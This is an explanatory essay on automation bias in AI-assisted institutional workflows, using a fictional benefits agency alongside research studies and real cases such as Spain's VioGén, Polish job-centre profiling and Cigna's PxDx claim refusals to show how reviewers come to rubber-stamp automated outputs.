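# Automation bias in institutional workflows: how AI classifications, approvals and drafted records affect the responsibility of human reviewers

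## What automation bias is and how a case moves through an AI-assisted workflow

Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output of an automated system, or the absence of a warning from it, without enough checking. Researchers first studied it in aviation, but it now matters in offices too. Banks, hospitals, benefit agencies and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases, propose decisions and write documents, and they often require a human reviewer to approve the result before it takes effect. This review protects the public only from the errors that the reviewer notices.

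Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. For example, a benefits officer might sign a refusal because the system overstated the applicant's income, although a payslip in the file shows the right figure. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If no alert appears, the same officer might approve a claim for a flat that the applicant left in spring, although the end date is on the second page of the lease.

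Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means too little monitoring of a system that usually works. For example, after the system has sorted cases accurately for months, an officer who also answers the phone stops opening the attachments. Institutions want appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. An officer who accepts a rent calculation that matches the lease, then corrects the next one because it does not match, is relying on the system appropriately. An officer who has redone every sum by hand since seeing one bad calculation last year shows the opposite failing to complacency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

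In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that how much checking is enough depends on the evidence within a person's reach. In what they call weak automation bias, the officer never opens the payslip. In strong automation bias, the officer opens it, sees the lower figure and signs the refusal anyway, assuming that the system must be right. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference. A mistake made when no contrary evidence was accessible is not automation bias, and they would also allow mistakes that come from an unreasonable workload to fall outside the term. An officer with ninety seconds per case and a payslip three screens away has still acted on a wrong output, but "bias" does not explain the mistake well.

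### Where the idea comes from

Concern about automation bias predates the term. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants whose designers had automated what they could and left the rest to a human operator, who had to watch the machine and step in when it failed. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The skills the operator needs to step in also fade with disuse. Bainbridge called judging the computer's decisions an "impossible task" for the operator, because the plant installed the computer to do the job better than the operator can, which leaves the operator with no obvious standard to judge it by.

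In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...", and measured it in experiments. Their definition has since appeared in office research, including *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring. In one of the experiments, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, eighty students worked at a simulated flight display, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

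On the six events without an announcement, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the other 88 events. A system can therefore improve an institution's results and still introduce errors that its staff would not otherwise have made.

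The students who used the aid estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They followed its mistakes anyway, so a general awareness that the machine was fallible did not lead them to check it. These were undergraduates performing a joystick task at the same time, unlike a caseworker reviewing a file. But professionals have also followed wrong automated advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who received that advice, 75% followed it, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

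People can follow a device even when they believe it is wrong almost one time in five. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained this in terms of attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and the paper argued that automation bias depends on similar processes. It found both in experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, were more hopeful, and the disagreement is still unresolved. Their review of 74 studies, focused on healthcare, found that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, but it listed training and an emphasis on accountability among the things that reduce the effect.

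### What the recent reviews conclude

Most of this early evidence came from cockpits and clinics. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* points out that research on public administration is recent and still scarce. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, gathered 35 experimental studies from 2015 onwards, with 19,774 participants. Eleven concern healthcare and three public administration. The usual measure is how often people agree with a recommendation that the experimenters know is wrong.

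Professional experience gives the best protection in these studies, but that protection is far from complete. In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These results do not transfer directly to daily work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Few institutions would knowingly keep a system with that error rate, and the experiment does not show how the same radiologists would behave with a system that rarely errs.

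Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining an AI's recommendation is often not enough to improve people's decisions, and in several studies explanations strengthened misplaced trust. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard, and those who checked more thoroughly decided more accurately. Warning them about possible errors increased checking, but emphasizing personal responsibility had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti also say that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. That is a strong conclusion to base on one experiment of this size and an earlier review, especially since Kupfer and colleagues cite flight simulations in which responsibility did reduce the bias.

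Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants followed advice that agreed with what they already believed and discounted advice that did not, which is confirmation bias. Two of the three, one on decisions about teachers' contracts and one with Dutch-style "congruent or incongruent" advice to police officers,

 that is, advice that either matched or contradicted the officers' own view, are among the only three studies from public administration. The third, by Agudo and colleagues, points the other way: people who saw an AI assessment of a defendant's guilt before forming their own were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong. In the field closest to case handling, then, the evidence is both thin and divided. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain people who rate AI advice poorly and follow it all the same, as radiologists did in another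 experiment. For an applicant the difference may hardly matter, since a wrong refusal goes through either way. It matters a good deal to anyone who wants to prevent the next one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence for it has accumulated in tasks where AI generates text or other content. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The report also notes that researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice. There is therefore good reason to expect some automation bias in an office that adopts AI, but no published figure from which the office could predict how much.

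### Six steps through an invented agency

The running example is a fictional benefits agency, and all its figures are invented. The agency decides 10,000 claims for help with rent each month. An AI system processes every claim and gets 300 of them (3%) wrong.

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that the agency's reviewers change or reject, whether or not those outputs were wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they detect and correct. If the reviewers change 300 outputs in a month, the override rate is 3%, the same as the AI's error rate, which looks healthy. But if only 60 of those changes correct wrong outputs, the reviewers have caught 60 of the month's 300 errors, a catch rate of 20%, and 240 errors remain. If the other 240 changes turned right decisions into wrong ones, the agency would issue 480 wrong decisions, compared with 300 without review.

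One of the 300 errors concerns a claimant who earns 1,400 dollars a month. At intake, the first step, the claimant uploads a form, a lease and a payslip for August. The AI extracts the figures and fills in a case summary, but it mistakes the year-to-date total on the payslip, 11,200 dollars, for a month's pay. An officer first opens the file after this step. The summary appears first and the scanned payslip is behind a link, so the officer initially sees the facts of the case as the AI recorded them.

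The system then classifies and routes the claim. It compares 11,200 dollars with the income limit, labels the claim "clearly ineligible" and places it in a queue for quick refusals. The officer sees the label and the next case in the queue. By then the routing has determined who will handle the claim and roughly how long they will spend on it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes how automated triage can determine the type or quality of human judgement that a case gets. If the label had been "income unclear", the claim might have gone to a specialist who reads payslips.

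At the third step, the AI drafts a refusal letter and a note for the file. Both are AI-drafted records, which are documents that AI writes and a person signs or files. The officer sees finished prose, in which the system has already chosen the reasons and left out whatever it did not treat as relevant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a long text is harder to check than a risk score because there is often no single correct answer to compare it with. Every sentence in this refusal letter follows from the income figure, so an officer who checks only whether the letter makes sense will find that it does.

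The reviewer then sees the summary and the letter, and can approve the system's result with a click. Correcting it means opening the scan, retyping the figure and replacing the letter. This difference in effort probably matters. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues report, people annotating data with AI help were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Repetition adds to the problem. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, ask users for permission along the way. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue".

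When the officer files the case, the letter goes out, the payment system closes the claim, and the note enters the register under the officer's name. The AI's reading of the payslip is now an official finding. Unless the agency stores the AI's original output and a log of what the officer opened, nobody can later tell whether the officer checked the figure before approving it.

In the sixth step, others use the record, possibly months later. An appeals clerk opens the file, or a second agency consults it before deciding on help with childcare. They see a signed finding that the claimant earns 11,200 dollars a month, and they may copy it into their own records, where a correction at the first agency might never reach it. An official at the second agency who relies on the figure may not be showing automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because the finding carries a colleague's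 name and the payslip that contradicts it is in another agency's files.

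## How automated classification and routing steer the person who handles the case

A case may have been labelled "clearly ineligible" months before a second agency copies the wrong income figure from it. The label gave the officer an answer before they had seen any evidence and influenced where they looked, although it formally decided nothing because the officer still had to sign.

### The first answer on the screen

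Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or judgement that one meets. Researchers often measure it by treating a person's final estimate as a mixture:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × system's estimate

The weight w measures how much a person relies on a system's figure, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it outright. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) estimated this weight for 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. Each expert judged the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a working system whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and far off for the rest.

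In the second round, the experts' own earlier estimates carried a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates 0.44. Under the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The AI helped overall, reducing the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

A small change in an expert's estimate can matter when the estimate is near a threshold. Direct DNA sequencing of a tumour requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and with fewer the test may give a false negative. An expert who would have estimated 20% but gives equal weight to an AI estimate of 40% arrives at 30%, which wrongly puts the sample above the threshold if the first estimate was right. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong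 one in 38.

Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 assessments. Because the total includes assessments where the AI was right, the rate understates how often a wrong suggestion overturns a correct judgement. However, some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between one day and another, which would inflate the rate. Tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, and the experts never made a second estimate without the AI for comparison.

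A weight near one half can be rational, as Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a person should move about halfway towards advice that is well meant and independent of their own view. Hospitals should still be concerned that the experts moved towards the AI even on images where its estimate was poor, although less strongly. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown, but their average error was 28 points with it and 19 without. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less.

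These experts had formed their own view before they saw the machine's output, but the benefits officer sees the label "clearly ineligible" first and may never form an independent view.

### What the label sends people to look for

A careful officer who reads "clearly ineligible: income" will check the income. The summary shows 11,200 dollars and the limit is far lower, so the label seems correct. To find the mistake, the officer would have to ask whether 11,200 dollars is a month's pay, and nothing in the label prompts that question. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, describes this problem in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Before the system makes a recommendation, it chooses the relevant data and draws inferences from it, and the reviewer then judges what those steps have left on the screen.

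An IT service desk can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an employee reports being locked out of an account for the third time this week, and the system files the ticket under "password reset, low priority". The analyst resets the password within two minutes and closes the ticket. The lockouts came from someone trying to guess the password. The analyst might have seen this in the login history, but people do not usually open it to reset a password. If the system had filed the ticket under "possible account attack", the analyst would have started with the login history.

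There is some evidence that automated help redirects attention in code review, where developers examine a colleague's proposed change before it joins the shared program. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor issues but no additional serious defects. They suggest that the assistance can draw attention towards the easier problems. A team that counted comments per review would see an improvement even though its reviewers had found no additional serious defects.

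Their own proposal is a chain of AI-supported stages: writing up the change, adding context, choosing a reviewer, reviewing the code and looking back at the process afterwards. Each stage would pass its output to the next to give reviewers the background to a change, but this would also pass on mistakes. Suppose a developer repairs a fault that sometimes charges customers twice, and the software links the change to the wrong issue, a request to tidy the layout of the payment page. The repair is then described as a layout change. The software picks a reviewer who knows about layout, and the AI comments on the code by comparing it with the layout request. The reviewer may work carefully for an hour without asking whether a customer could still be charged twice. Afterwards, the team's history lists the repair as a layout change that passed review, and that record can be used when the next change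 is reviewed.

In this invented case, every step after the wrong link follows sensibly from the one before, so the mistake is hard to find by checking any later step on its own. Kamalı and colleagues want people to keep control at important points in the chain, but that would help here only if somebody checks the link itself against the code.

### Cases that nobody opens

Classification can also keep a case away from people. Suppose the benefits agency receives a claim from a tenant who faces eviction in ten days. The eviction notice is on the fourth page of an attachment, and the system misses it and puts the claim in the standard queue. An officer opens it five weeks later. This is an error of omission, but it would be odd to accuse the officer of trusting the machine too much, because the officers were working through the urgent queue, as the agency had asked, and nothing in it mentioned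 this tenant.

Banks face the same difficulty when they look for money laundering. Their software scores transactions and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold, and an investigator then closes the alert or takes it further. When an alert is mistaken, the investigator finds an ordinary house purchase, for example, and records the false alarm. But no investigator sees a suspicious transfer that stays below the threshold, and the bank may learn of it only from the police or another bank. The bank therefore collects plenty of evidence about false alarms and very little about missed transfers. If it then adjusts the software using the cases that investigators confirmed, the software mostly gets better at finding the kinds of cases it already finds. Experiments on pathologists or teachers cannot measure how often this kind of mistake happens in a bank or at a service desk, because people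 there may never see the misclassified case.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system that divided unemployed people into three profiles, each with different kinds of help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the score used 24 pieces of data, some from an interview in which staff had to fit answers into a list, such as 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. About 30% of people were placed in the third profile, meant for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction. They could in theory apply for some assistance, but the job centres had little to offer them.

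Jobseekers could not challenge the computer's result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* recounts that the labour ministry treated the algorithm as "not public information" and refused to disclose it until an administrative court decided otherwise in 2016. So a person wrongly put in the third profile had little basis for objecting. The job centre had no easy way to discover the mistake, because if it never offers someone a training course, it never sees whether the course would have led to a job.

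In Spain, a low risk category can leave a victim of domestic violence in danger. Since 2007, police have used a program called VioGén to estimate the risk of further abuse. An officer asks the victim questions, such as whether the abuser used a weapon, and the software produces a risk level. Women at higher levels received more protection, such as regular patrols near their home and monitoring of the abuser's movements, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report. In November 2024, about 85% of the more than 100,000 active cases were in categories of little risk.

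Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, received a low risk score in 2022. The police accepted it, and she went home without further protection. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The New York Times found dozens of other women who were murdered after being scored as low risk or no risk.

The number of deaths among women with low scores cannot by itself show that the scores are bad. In an invented example, 85,000 women with low scores each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed, and 15,000 women with higher scores each face a risk of 1 in 2,000. One would expect 8.5 killings in the first group and 7.5 in the second. More than half of the victims would have had a low score, even though the system had correctly identified the group in which each woman was in five times as much danger.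 When most cases are rated low-risk, many of the worst outcomes will occur among them even if the system is good, which is a reason to keep looking at some low-risk cases, however accurate the system is on average.

The updated version, VioGén 2, can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk, and it requires police to enter more information about her. The "no risk" label gave officers the clearest reason to look no further into a case. Removing it will help less if officers come to treat "low risk" the same way.

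### What a 95% acceptance rate leaves open

Spanish officers may overrule VioGén and are trained in how to do so. But The Star and Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* both report that they accepted its scores about 95% of the time. Eticas, which studies the social effects of technology, reverse-engineered the system from outside after the Spanish ministry did not take up its offer of a free internal audit. It concludes that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. In Poland, early statistics showed that staff changed the computer's result in just under 1 in 100 cases.

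Like the override rate at the benefits agency, these figures do not show whether the accepted results were right. Police could accept 95% of scores by changing only the wrong ones or by changing 5% at random. Officers who use a good tool well can also be expected to agree with it often, yet the EDPS calls the use of a risk tool by police in Durham, England, a "classic case of automation bias" because officers frequently followed its assessment of whether a suspect would reoffend.

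A low override rate is informative once the institution knows how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so the share of errors they catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. The benefits agency's system makes 300 errors in 10,000 claims. If its officers changed 1% of outputs, as the Polish staff did, they would make 100 changes and catch at most a third of the errors. If they changed 5%, as the Spanish police did, they would make 500 changes and could catch anywhere from none to all of the errors.

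This calculation is only as accurate as the error rate used in it. In the benefits case, a payslip can show whether the system was wrong. It is much less clear what would make a particular VioGén score wrong. A woman with a low score may be harmed even though her risk really was low, and a woman with a high score may stay safe because police patrolled outside her home. A useful check would need careful comparison across many cases. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the interior ministry has rarely given academics access to the data, and that nobody has used it to audit the algorithm independently. An expert interviewed by the BBC said there were no good answers about how police use the tool in their decisions.

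The acceptance rate also doesn't show why people accept. In Poland, staff accepted results mostly because they lacked the time to consider each one, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They do not seem to have thought highly of the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. An employee can think a score is worthless and still confirm it 99 times out of 100 if confirming it is quick and nobody will question it. The EDPS describes the same hesitation among reviewers generally, because overriding a recommendation exposes them to personal risk if the system later turns out to have been right.

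Practice also differed between Polish job centres. In many areas the computer's result was in effect the decision, while elsewhere staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional practice and the technology itself all shaped how well frontline staff could oversee it, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention. Warning staff about bias may therefore do little to produce more useful corrections if they need more time and a supervisor who will back them.

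### When it makes sense to follow the system

Reviewers often do better to defer. The agency's system is right on 97% of claims. Suppose an officer working alone, with the usual time per case, would be right on 90%. The agency would make 300 mistakes a month if officers always followed the system and 1,000 if they always followed their own judgement. An officer who knows this and has no particular reason to doubt the claim in front of them should probably sign.

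*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which professionals would have done better by deferring more to AI. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of real applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how many sums the person they hired had solved, or how much money the borrower had returned. Some decided alone, and others had a recommendation from one of two kinds of AI. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" AI took them into account and favoured men and Germans. The participants knew which kind they had.

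Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Yet even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The conclusion is reasonable for individual choices, but the discriminatory AI still changed the overall pattern. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. A recommendation that people mostly seem to ignore can still shift thousands of decisions slightly in the same direction, and an institution watching only for staff who blindly agree would miss this. The experiment also shows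 that "reasonable" needs a qualification, because following the generic AI would have paid most participants better but would have meant choosing applicants partly by sex and nationality.

Radiologists too gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although additional information about the patient did. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. If both rest partly on the same shadow in the image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the radiologist has counted the shadow twice. The same person can therefore undervalue the AI when it disagrees and be too reassured when it agrees.

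The benefits officer still has reason not to sign the refusal. The system's 97% accuracy is an average over all claims, and it stops being the relevant figure once the officer sees a payslip that contradicts the summary. Suppose such a contradiction is visible in 200 of the 300 claims the system gets wrong, and in only 20 of the 9,700 it gets right, perhaps because those claimants have since changed jobs. The system is then wrong in 91% of the 220 claims with a contradiction. Even an officer whose judgement is usually worse than the system's would be mistaken to trust it in those claims.

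Following the system can be sensible for each officer but not for the agency. If every officer follows it on every claim, the agency makes the same 300 mistakes it would make without them. It still pays for the review, and it can still assure claimants that a person has checked their case. If the agency wants the review to catch errors, it has to give officers some evidence that the system misread or did not use, and time to look at it. It also has to decide which claims warrant that time.

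### Wrong results that people resisted

Some studies find that people give no special weight to a computer's advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared an algorithm's prediction with the same prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm. Romeo and Conti's review counted one of these experiments, on teachers' contracts, among the few that found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

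The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce the selective pattern. The civil servants may have been unusually alert because it took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The series is also limited because it measures automation bias by comparing responses to algorithmic advice with responses to a human expert's advice. If people accept wrong advice from both equally readily, the results would show no automation bias, even though people are still following wrong advice.

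In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the same kind of comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers and found that the direction of the error mattered. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, making the proposed grade too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

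When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the distance from the fair grade was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. In every condition, the average teacher partly deferred to the proposed grade, correcting only some of the three-point error even though the right answer was nearly spelled out. Real grading is less clear-cut and more hurried, which could make teachers rely on the AI more or trust themselves more.

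It is uncertain why a harsh AI should get more credit than a harsh colleague. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. But the teachers answered questions about competence only after they had graded, and they rated human graders as more able in both situations. If the pattern holds outside schools, it would be bad for the claimant with the misread payslip, since a wrong refusal is a harsh error.

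The most encouraging result comes from actual casework in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score while they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the data behind the score, so staff saw wrong scores without knowing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the score influenced staff, but that they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

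An accidental fault is a better test than a laboratory task because the staff were handling real families and did not know that anyone would study their response. They could also notice a strange score by comparing it with information from the caller and the county's records. Patient information gave the radiologists the same advantage. The Polish clerk with no time to go through a file could not make use of such information, and neither can a benefits officer given ninety seconds and a link to a scanned payslip.

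## How approval becomes routine

The benefits officer receives the refusal with the misread payslip as a case summary, a finished letter and a button marked "approve". In twenty seconds, the officer can read the summary and see that the letter matches it. In two minutes, the officer could open the scanned payslip, find the line for August and notice that 11,200 dollars is the total since January. Approving the letter takes one click, while correcting it and writing a reason for the file takes perhaps six minutes.

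The agency settles most of what makes approval routine before a claim arrives. It chooses what the screen shows first, how many officers share the queue and what a correction involves. An officer can still try to open every payslip, but the habit is hard to keep up when errors are rare, the queue is long, managers measure speed, and rejecting takes more work than accepting.

### What two minutes a claim would buy

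Suppose officers catch 70% of the system's errors when they spend two minutes on each claim, and 20% when they spend twenty seconds. Neither rate comes from a study. The agency still has 10,000 claims a month, and the system gets 300 of them wrong.

| | Two minutes a claim | Twenty seconds a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours a month | 333 | 56 |
| Errors caught | 210 | 60 |
| Wrong records left | 90 | 240 |
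| Errors caught per hour | 0.63 | 1.08 |

Careful review takes 278 more hours a month than quick review, about the working time of two full-time officers, and prevents 150 more wrong records. Each additional error caught therefore takes 1 hour and 51 minutes. Making the corrections, at six minutes each, adds 21 hours to careful review and 6 to quick review, which changes the comparison little. Two hours of an officer's time seems worth spending to spare someone a wrongful refusal of help with rent. But quick review catches more errors per hour, and a manager who looked only at that ratio would choose it.

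The result depends heavily on the 70% catch rate. If officers caught only 30% of the errors when they spent two minutes on each claim, the agency would spend the same 278 hours to catch 30 more errors, or more than nine hours per error. This could easily happen, since Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experts made as many harmful reversals without a countdown as with one. Extra time helps only if the officer spends it on something that could contradict the summary, such as the scanned payslip.

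### When errors are rare

On average, one claim in 33 is wrong, but the officer doesn't notice every wrong one. What the officer experiences is closer to this:

noticed error rate = actual error rate × catch rate

If the system is wrong on 3% of claims and reviewers catch 20% of those errors, they notice errors on only 0.6% of claims, and the system appears to be right on the other 99.4%. Reviewers can't tell a missed error from a correct output, at least until somebody appeals. Hurried checking therefore makes the system look more reliable than it is, which makes it seem safe to check a little faster.

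In June 2026, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reported on complacency among people who review the work of AI agents. Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, said that if you check something every day and never find anything wrong, "your brain will tune out", even though a single error in 10,000 could be very expensive for a bank. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, said that bankers used to worry about AI making things up, but that the output is now so good that "it feels like the AI understands things better than we do". Hildebrand could see how people come to skip the checks.

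The article also gives figures from the information company Wolters Kluwer, which asked 230 US bank professionals for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and "shadow AI" (17%), which usually means AI tools that staff use without permission. The index describes the respondents as leaders in banking risk, compliance and AI, so the results show what managers fear but not how often a bank's reviewers miss an error.

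Claimants still benefit when errors become rarer. If the agency's system improved until it made 30 errors a month, officers who caught only 20% of them would leave 24 wrong records, far fewer than the 90 that careful review leaves today. But the agency would then be paying for 56 hours of review to catch six errors. Hall expects companies in that position to be tempted to remove the reviewers, since running the agents and the people together costs more. Removing them could be reasonable for some work if the remaining errors do little harm and somebody knows how many there are. An agency that relies on its officers' impressions wouldn't know, because the officers would have noticed only six of the 30.

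### More cases than hours

The time an officer can give to a claim follows from the staffing:

time per claim = reviewing hours available ÷ number of claims

If the agency schedules 56 hours of review for 10,000 claims, each claim gets about twenty seconds, even if the staff manual requires officers to open every attachment. An officer can spend longer on a difficult claim, but then other claims get less time or the backlog grows. Staff can see the backlog but not which of the refusals sent on time were wrong.

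AI that writes text makes this worse because it speeds up writing much more than reading. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang report what they heard from managers and specialists at a panel discussion in New Zealand. The person drafting a report used to do about 80% of the work, and an expert reviewer did the rest. Now someone with little knowledge of the subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but the reviewer needs hours to correct it and ends up doing more than 80% of the work. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go".

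These percentages are a panel's impressions and will differ between offices. The effects on staffing may matter more. Tate and Yang found that overloaded experts burn out and leave, and they warn that the junior colleagues who replace them may be quicker to trust and approve AI-generated content. Professional experience gave the best protection in the experiments Romeo and Conti reviewed, so an institution could lose its most useful reviewers by overworking them.

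Proper checking also takes time. Hall gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank would do better to have someone write the documents without the AI. Hall adds that there is commercial pressure to advertise the three minutes and leave out the hours of verification. A manager who has promised savings on that basis can keep the promise only if the review is short.

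### When speed is what gets measured

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, had expected incentives or missing skills to rank first in the bank survey. Duffus told American Banker that if a bank rewards people for getting through a process quickly, they will probably defer to the AI. An officer's speed is easy to measure because the software records every click, but measuring the catch rate requires someone to find the errors the officer missed. A manager who can see cases per hour but not missed errors will notice a slow officer before one who misses errors.

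The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of this. Its PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna covers the test or treatment. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, because many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

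In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna doctors were signing refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took ten seconds. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes a claim, the work would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly thirty doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Each month the medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

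Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse screening the claim and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test than to question it. PxDx made these refusals worth issuing by making approval quick. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save 2.4 million dollars. That is about 135 dollars per refusal, which an ordinary review would have used up. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PxDx, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors.

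Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, using software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, reported the company as saying that a physician individually reviews each claim that fails to match and receives no more than 50 at a time. Cigna also said that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of its claims, that the patients have already had their treatment, and that most of them pay nothing extra.

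Some of this is compatible with the reporting, since at an average of 1.2 seconds a claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little for the quality of the review, because a doctor can approve the results of a simple list without checking them as easily as those of a neural network. The main dispute is over what "individual review" consisted of. If the former employees are right that the doctors saw no patient records, "automation bias" is probably the wrong name for what happened. Jovchevski and colleagues reserve that term for people who have contrary evidence available, and these doctors would have had only a list of mismatched codes.

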